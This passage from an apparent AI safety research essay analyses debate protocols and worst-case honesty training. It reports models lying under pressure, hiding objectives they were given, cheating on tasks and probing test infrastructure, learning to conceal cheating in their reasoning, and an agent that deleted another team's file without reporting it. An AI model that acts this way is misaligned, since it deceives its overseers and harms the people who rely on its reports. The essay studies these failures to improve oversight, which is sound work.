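In high-stakes settings, the fourth claim fails by definition, since a few errors are enough to cause a disaster. The third fails because retraining corrects an error only after it has happened. A model could also behave well in training but differently in use, and the first serious difference might be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on proposed actions before the system carries them out, and developing tools to find situations in which a model would behave badly. They are far from confident that either will work.

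### Prover-estimator debate

The second claim requires a debate that no debater can win by defending a wrong answer. Earlier versions had a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater splits a false claim into many parts and no one can tell which part is false. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime even when finding its factors is infeasible. A debater who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

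Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol meant to solve this. The second debater, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. In the corrected version from July 2026, a debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes". The prover receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer.
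2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. A program draws true or false for each according to these probabilities and works out what the result implies for the current claim. The prover gains if this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the predicted direction, and loses if it differs in the other.
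4. The prover picks one sub-claim as the next current claim, and the process repeats, with more reward at stake each time.
5. After *d* rounds of splitting, the judge decides the last sub-claim directly.

If one of 100 sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one. The estimate for that sub-claim is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains very little.

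The protocol needs arguments that do not depend too delicately on any one part. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability *x* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ*x* of being wrong. If a claim is true when most studies support it, and two-thirds do, ρ is 4. If the claim requires all of 100 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 100. The first preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who then joined as authors found and fixed the error.

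Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two things about the corrected version. A prover that answers every question and sub-claim correctly, using ρ-stable arguments, earns an average of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. If a prover instead answers a fraction *w* of the questions wrongly, some estimator can hold its average reward to

$$\frac{1-w}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where η is an error term that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. The cost rises steeply with the number of sub-claims per round. Going from 5 to 10 multiplies the bound on the estimator's size by about 65,000. The proof also builds the estimator with a procedure that nobody can run in practice, because it needs the true answers. It therefore establishes that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one.

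Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, argued in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of the problem. The protocol rejects correct arguments that fail if any single step is wrong, such as most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this limits the protocol's usefulness, but point out that safety does not depend on stability, because a wrong answer still loses on average when the argument for it is unstable.

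### How many wrong answers survive

Their proof also gives a limit on *w* when training reaches only an approximate equilibrium. Let ε be an allowance for questions on which a correct prover lacks a stable argument or cannot answer some sub-claim. Such a prover could still earn at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$. The trained prover can earn slightly more than the formula above allows, because the trained estimator may fall short of its best response by up to δ. The trained prover may also fall short of its own best strategy by up to δ. Together these give

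$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}\ \le\ \frac{1-w}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta+2\delta$$

and therefore

$$w\ \le\ 2\varepsilon+\rho^{d+1}(\eta+2\delta)$$

Their Theorem 6.2 is the special case where η is $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ and δ is smaller than η. The three terms then add up to less than 2ε + ε + 2ε = 5ε, so the theorem states that the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

The factor $\rho^{d+1}$ makes the limit very sensitive to δ. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the factor is 256. If δ is 0.0001, the last term alone allows 256 × 2 × 0.0001, or 5.1%, of answers to be wrong. At that distance from equilibrium, the theorem's conditions require ε to be above 2.56%, so the theorem can't guarantee an error rate below 12.8%. The limit is this sensitive because answering everything correctly earns only 1/256, or 0.0039. A shortfall of 0.0001 is 2.6% of that, and both debaters can fall short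 by that much.

δ would have to be about 0.0000002 to bring the last term down to one wrong answer in 10,000. Deeper debates need even more precise training. With *d* = 10, keeping the term at 5% takes a δ of about 6 in a billion.

These are upper limits, and a real system might do much better. But they apply only to an average over questions, so every answer on a subject that makes up 2% of the questions could still be wrong.

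### Evidence from training

The first experiment with this protocol did not get near an equilibrium. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters on questions about long texts, with larger language models as judges. The estimator's accuracy with the smallest model stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. The sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

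Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium do not guarantee that a model can learn them, though they don't regard the result as refuting the theory. The result is a weak test of what debate could do with more computation, because the smallest model trained for at most 100 iterations and the prover was updated only in every fifth, or at most 20 times.

Simpler debates have worked better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied a large model that learned mathematics from the verdicts of a fixed language-model judge. It reports that debate slowed the model's exploitation of the judge's mistakes and gave a higher peak accuracy than training without a critic. But in early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won on almost every prompt, because the judge favored length. The researchers had to limit the debaters to at most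 150 words, and they think exploiting the judge is probably the normal outcome without such restrictions.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate on code and logic problems improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better at recognizing correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and further rebuttals made no difference.

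Even a successful run would be hard to certify. If the reward from one debate has a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring the average reward with a standard error of 0.0001 takes 25 million debates.

### A guarantee for each question

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a protocol whose guarantee holds for every question separately. It applies to the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but needs no probability estimates:

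1. The prover answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and says whether each is true. These statements must imply the prover's answer.
2. The second debater, the challenger, calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above the agreed limit ρ, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a sub-claim at random. It chooses the probabilities so that, if the conclusion is false, the pick has at least a 1 in ρ chance of being a false statement.
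4. The debate continues on that sub-claim. After *d* rounds, the judge decides the last one, and the prover loses if its statement was wrong.

Suppose a claim is true if most of the 90 published papers on a subject support it, and the prover says that 60 do. If the claim is false, at most 45 papers support it, so at least 15 of the prover's 60 statements are false. A challenger who checks one of the 60 at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie, even without knowing which statements are false. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false statement could reverse the result. A random check might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of catching the lie, so the challenger can object that the argument is too sensitive.

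Over *d* rounds, the chances multiply, so a wrong answer loses a single run with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, or 1 in 64 for ρ = 4 and *d* = 3. A prover that answers correctly never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the answer after any loss. At 1 in 64, it takes 293 runs to catch a wrong answer with 99% probability and 878 to reduce the chance of missing it to one in a million. In general, Li and colleagues show that a number of runs proportional to $\rho^d\log n$ is enough, where *n* is the length of the question. Checking every final sub-claim would take far longer, because there are 970,299 of them if each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of three levels.

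They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn how the judge decides only by asking the judge questions. When every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final sub-claims are different, a checker that is right with 99% probability needs at least $0.98\,\rho^d$ judgments, which is 63 in the example.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, and a wrong answer loses only on average over many questions. The new guarantee still requires that the prover can answer every sub-claim and has an argument that is stable enough. Without such an argument, the prover loses even when its answer is right.

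The protocol also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. The theory treats the judge's verdict on a final sub-claim as the truth, so if the judge is systematically biased, the biased answer wins and counts as correct. Even if the judge is wrong about only 1% of the final sub-claims that the challenger picks, an honest prover wins all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. A more lenient rule could allow a few losses, but it would work reliably only if the judge's error rate were well below 1 in 64.

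### From the game to the trained model

A trained model may not be honest on every question, even if honesty is the best strategy on each one. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues analyze the game and do not train a model. Training draws questions from some distribution and raises the average reward, so each question counts in proportion to how often it appears.

Suppose the prover gets 1 for winning a single run and 0 for losing, the challenger follows the protocol exactly, and the judge makes no mistakes. If the prover is wrong on a fraction *w* of the questions, its average reward may fall by as little as *w*/64. If training stops within 0.0001 of the best possible average, up to 0.64% of answers can be wrong. This limit drops to about 0.01% if each question gets 293 runs and the prover is rewarded only for winning them all. Both limits are much lower than the 5.1% for prover-estimator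 debate at the same distance from the best average, but a subject that makes up one question in 10,000 could still get a wrong answer every time. Occasional lies on ordinary questions reduce the average reward just as little, and training seldom samples them.

The guarantee for each question applies more directly if the developer runs the debate on an answer before using it. The number of wrong answers left after training then matters less, because the debate checks the specific answer to be used. Buhl and colleagues plan such a check, in which a company uses a research paper only if the paper passes several debates. Because each answer requires hundreds of judgments, the method is more practical for a few important decisions than for everything a model writes.

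Training on debates can also magnify the judge's mistakes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that must learn the right answers from verdicts alone, without knowing in advance how the judge decides. They constructed problems on which the best learner makes *m* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least a number proportional to *m* × *k* if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, *k* wrong labels cause only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. Lechner and colleagues also found problems that competing debaters never learn but cooperating ones learn after a fixed number of mistakes. These constructed cases do not show how often such problems arise, but they rule out any general guarantee that a good debate game and a nearly perfect judge will produce a model that is nearly always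 right.

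## Can a language model be trained for worst-case honesty?

Debate rewards answers that a judge accepts as correct, which may differ from what the model believes. A developer could instead train for honesty by naming the situations in which a model might lie and concentrating training on the one where it lies most. No published experiment appears to have trained a model for worst-case honesty, either with named groups or with a tail objective such as CVaR. The evidence on whether it would work comes from related methods, tests of honesty, and calculations of how much data and how accurate a grader it would need.

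The closest method is WARDEN, from *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). It makes small changes to the model's internal representation of a prompt to provoke bad responses, and trains the model to prefer good ones anyway. Earlier methods of this kind average the loss over all the altered examples, while WARDEN gives the hardest ones more weight, within a divergence ball, with little extra computation. It is designed to make models resist attacks. *RobustDebias* (2026) applies group DRO to demographic bias, with groups such as sentences that contain gendered language or religious terms. Neither method trains a model to say what it believes. RePULSe, which searches for rare low-reward outputs, could in principle use an honesty grader as its reward model, but its experiments were on toxic and harmful text.

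### The candidate objective

Let $P_g$ be the distribution of prompts in situation *g*, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if response *y* to prompt *x* is dishonest and 0 otherwise. The dishonesty rate in that situation is

$$D_g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

and the worst-group objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ D_g(\theta)$$

This is group DRO with a dishonesty rate in place of the loss. Since the rate depends on sampled text, a developer would minimize it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an honest response and 0 for a dishonest one. The developer would give more weight to situations where the rate is high.

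Training for worst-case honesty avoids a conflict that can arise in worst-group training on preferences, where different groups of people may want incompatible answers. Being honest in one situation doesn't require being dishonest in another. The drawbacks are mainly in grading and refusals.

Scoring all the rollouts for a prompt together, by the share that are dishonest, doesn't work with GRPO, because GRPO only compares a prompt's rollouts with one another and a score they all share cancels out. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes this problem in training models to produce outcomes with the probabilities they state. Its solution assigns credit to each rollout, raising the probability of outcomes the model produces too rarely and lowering the probability of those it produces too often.

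For honesty, each rollout therefore needs its own grade. Even then, as in Prompt-GDRO, a prompt on which every rollout fails provides no signal, although a worst-group objective should fix such prompts first. Comparing each reward with the average for the whole situation, instead of the prompt's average, would restore the signal whenever the model is honest on some of the situation's other prompts.

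### Situations from the MASK benchmark

MASK offers a ready-made set of groups. Ren and colleagues wrote prompts of six types:

- **Known facts:** the situation gives the model a reason to misreport a widely documented fact.
- **Situation-provided facts:** private instructions tell the model certain facts and encourage it to tell the user something else.
- **Doubling down:** the model has already stated a falsehood and can either repeat or correct it.
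- **Fabricated statistics:** the task tempts the model to invent or alter figures.
- **Continuations:** the user supplies a draft that contains falsehoods and asks the model to continue it.
- **Disinformation:** the user asks for text that spreads a false claim.

Averaged over all the models tested, none of the six types had a disproportionate share of the lies. If the same is true of a particular model, worst-group training on these types would differ little from average training. But the average could hide large differences within one model, and a developer could also choose narrower groups, such as questions about its own products.

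Ren and colleagues also ran most models ten times on each prompt and counted the prompts on which a model lied at least once. The table gives percentages of prompts for four of the models. "Neither" covers evasions, refusals and cases without a consistent belief.

| Model | Honest, one run | Lie, one run | Neither, one run | At least one lie in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 |
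| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 |

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same 26.6% chance of lying on every prompt, ten runs would produce at least one lie on about 95% of prompts. The actual figure was 42.1%, so its lies were concentrated on certain prompts. On the prompts where it lied at least once, it must have lied in roughly 63% of runs on average (26.6/42.1). This favors group methods, provided someone can describe what those prompts have in common.

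### How many answers a guarantee takes

About 3,000 graded answers with no dishonest ones are enough to give a developer 95% confidence that the dishonesty rate in one situation is below 0.1%. If the rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of finding no dishonest answer among *n* would be $0.999^n$, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000.

With 50 situations, each one needs a stricter test because the 5% risks of error add up. Dividing the 5% among them leaves a 0.1% risk for each, and $0.999^n$ falls to 0.1% at about 6,900 answers per situation, or about 345,000 in total.

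Even a very honest model would almost certainly fail this test. With a dishonesty rate of 0.01% in every situation, a tenth of the allowed rate, it would give about 35 dishonest answers among the 345,000. To have a 95% chance of giving none, it would need a rate of about one in seven million. A more useful test allows some failures and takes a larger sample. If the developer accepts up to seven dishonest answers among 19,600 in each situation, the test gives the same confidence, and the model with a 0.01% rate has about a 95% chance of passing in all 50 situations. This test requires almost a million graded answers in total.

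The prompts also have to be new and drawn at random from the situation. MASK has 1,500 prompts, or 250 per type if the types are equally large. Twelve answers to each of 250 prompts make 3,000 answers, but they mostly show how the model behaves on those 250 prompts. A model that never lied on any of them might still lie every time on up to 1.2% of other prompts of that type, at 95% confidence.

Finding the worst situation during training can take far fewer graded answers. When a model lies about 40% of the time, 300 graded answers give its rate with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which is accurate enough to guide the group weights. At low rates, sampling noise can hide which situation is worse. Suppose the model's true lying rates in two situations are 0.1% and 0.2%, and the developer grades 3,000 answers from each. There is about a one in five chance that the situation with the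 lower rate will show at least as many lies as the other, and the algorithm would then give the worse situation no extra weight.

Because group DRO can lose its effect once a model fits its training data, the developer should measure these rates on held-out prompts.

### A grader accurate enough for rare lies

The calculations above assume a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the grader catches every dishonest answer but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 0.1% of answers are dishonest. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 100 dishonest and 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of its flags are correct, so training on these grades would mostly penalize honest answers.

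The objective could also concentrate on the wrong situation. Suppose the model lies in 0.5% of answers in one situation, where the grader wrongly flags 0.2% of honest answers. In a second situation, the model lies in only 0.1% of answers, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The grader flags 0.7% of answers in the first situation and 1.1% in the second, so the objective puts its weight on the second, where there is little dishonesty to remove. The model might learn to use phrasing the grader doesn't flag without necessarily becoming more honest.

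Topic CVaR corrected for a similar problem by subtracting a baseline from each topic's loss. A developer could likewise subtract each situation's false-alarm rate, but measuring a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points takes about a million answers already known to be honest. Having people review the flags is more practical. The test with 345,000 answers would produce about 3,800 flags, which a small team could check. The review would not find lies that the grader missed, though. If the grader catches only half of all lies, a test that seems to show a lying rate below 0.1% only shows that it is below 0.2%.

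The limited agreement between Ren and colleagues' automated and manual labels shows that existing graders are far from this standard. They also tested the automated labels by asking GPT-4o, with the pressure to lie removed, whether it had lied earlier. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases labeled as clearly honest or dishonest.

Graders may do better at detecting reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the checks on a task while violating its purpose. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases in programming tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids such judges by building detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that a program can identify cheating automatically. Honesty training could use a similar approach. For MASK's situation-provided facts, the prompt contains the truth,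 so the grader doesn't have to work out what the model believes. But a model trained this way could learn to be honest only when the relevant facts appear in its instructions.

At the rates MASK found, these problems are much less serious. If a model lies 30% of the time and a grader has a 1% false-alarm rate, about 98% of the grader's flags are correct. Worst-group training could therefore probably reduce high rates of lying with existing tools. Reducing a rate from 1% to 0.1%, and showing that it has fallen that far, is much harder.

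### Meeting the target by not answering

A model can also lower its lying rate by refusing to answer. MASK doesn't count evasion as lying, and its honesty score is one minus the lying rate. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored best among the models Ren and colleagues tested because it lied on 13.1% of prompts. But it was explicitly honest on only 13.9%, and on the other 73.0% it evaded, refused or had no consistent belief. A worst-group objective on the lying rate alone would treat all of these as successes.

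One remedy is to charge for abstaining. Let $A_g(\theta)$ be the rate at which the model avoids answering in situation *g* although it has a belief, and let *c* be the cost of doing so compared with a lie:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \big\{D_g(\theta)+c\,A_g(\theta)\big\}$$

The abstention penalty *c* should be below 1, so that abstaining is better than lying. It must also be higher than the grader's false-alarm rate. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest answer has an expected penalty of 0.01, and with a *c* of 0.005 the model would do better never to answer.

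The right value of *c* depends on the situation. Refusing to write disinformation is a good response and should carry no penalty, but refusing to say whether a test passed withholds information the user needs. The grader must also distinguish evasion from ignorance, because penalizing "I don't know" would encourage guessing.

Misleading omissions are harder to deal with. MASK measures only explicit falsehoods, so a model could satisfy an objective based on it by making true statements that leave out the important fact.

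### What current honesty training achieves

Existing methods optimize average performance and rely on generalization for the worst cases. Ren and colleagues tried two simple methods on Llama 2 models. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Training the models' internal activations to resemble those produced by prompts for honesty raised it by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively. The score counts evasion as honest, so some of these gains could come from more evasion.

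OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported a much larger effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert action. Covert action here means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

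These rates are averages, so the rate in a particular test could be much higher. If the 26 tests count equally, an average of 0.4% could come from a rate of 10.4% in one test and zero in the others. The trained models' reasoning also included more references to possibly being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The rates in ordinary use could therefore be higher than in the tests.

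Other methods train a model to admit what it has done, which can't be taken for granted. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) trains a model to write a confession after its answer, stating whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the answer, which removes one reason to hide it. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, GPT-5 Thinking misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. The method aims to expose violations and does not directly make them rarer.

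Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two training examples from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. Each example also included a follow-up question about whether the answer was true, and an honest reply. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, none of which involved secret goals.

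They then tested the model on tasks of 20 to 150 turns, in which private instructions told it to pursue an objective and keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to book flights for visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines, despite the higher prices. In another, it secretly sent the user's location to an outside email address. Afterward, the researchers asked the model about its objectives.

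The original model always denied having a hidden objective, while the fine-tuned one almost always admitted it. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of detections that are correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. When the model had no hidden objective, it claimed one in at most 1% of cases. This is strong evidence that honesty training can generalize far beyond its training examples.

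However, generalization varied between tasks. When Li and colleagues asked what the objective was, the model revealed 100% of the details on the best task and 28% on the worst. Giving it an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks. Starting with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one led to more denials. The model also pursued its hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as successfully as it had before fine-tuning.

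All the hidden objectives came from written instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would reveal a goal it acquired in training. The method could also make a model reveal instructions that a developer had good reason to keep confidential.

### When a penalty hides the behavior

Honesty training can fail if it penalizes admissions more effectively than the behavior they describe. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small, and no production model came from it.

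During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track actual cheating, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned cases rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

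A grader that counted only admitted shortcuts would have shown an improvement. A worst-group objective with such a grader could make matters worse, because it would put the most weight on the situations where the model admits the most shortcuts. This is a reason to reward admissions separately, as in OpenAI's confessions, and to check behavior in other ways, such as with tasks where a program can detect cheating.

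Failures can also change form. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Without a rule against cheating, 37.1% of successful runs involved it, compared with 3.4% in an earlier study. The two studies used different models and conditions, so stricter auditing may explain only part of the difference.

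The strictest instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating would count as failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under the stricter wording. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. Kouremetis changed only the prompts, but training could have a similar effect. If the named groups cover only web searches, a worst-group objective would not directly penalize a shift to another method.

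### How failure rates vary between models and scenarios

Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

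Cheating isn't always dishonest by the definition used here, but cheating and dishonesty often occur together. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

A model can have a low average cheating rate over 25 scenarios and still cheat often in one of them. With an average of 0.8%, it could cheat in up to 20% of runs in one scenario if it never cheats in the others. With 4.1%, it could cheat every time in one scenario, and with 8.0%, in two. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data for each of the 11 environments that contain the scenarios, so developers can check whether cheating is concentrated in a few of them. But the test repeats each variant only five times. Even the average for Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2% to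 7.8%, and rates for single environments must be less certain.

### Worst-case training, generalization and limits on harm

The case for worst-case training is strongest when a developer can name situations where the model often lies and a program can check its answers. But a developer might get much of the benefit by sampling those situations equally often and selecting the version of the model that lies least often in its worst situation. Such simple methods came close to group DRO in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, but nobody has tested whether the same holds for honesty. An experiment could compare average training, equal sampling and a worst-group objective on the same prompts, and use held-out situations to test whether honesty generalizes.

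Average training has produced larger gains in honesty than any worst-case method has shown. Anti-scheming training reduced covert actions about thirtyfold on tests that differed from its training tasks, and 770 simple examples were enough to make a model admit hidden objectives. Average training can also generalize to situations that nobody thought to specify, which group DRO does not directly address. But generalization has no guarantee, and it can spread bad behavior as well as good. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

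A developer can also accept a low average rate of dishonesty and limit the harm that any one lie can do. Suppose an AI agent writes a million reports a year and 0.4% of them, or 4,000, are dishonest. If an independent check catches 95% of those, 200 get through, which may be tolerable if people can reverse the resulting decisions. This approach can work with the rates that training already achieves, and it doesn't require a list of situations. However, a model that can predict which reports the check will miss could lie mainly in those, and the check would then catch far fewer than 95% of the lies.

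When a single lie could do irreversible harm, as in a report used to decide whether to release a dangerous system, the developer should repeat the underlying test without relying on the model's account of it.
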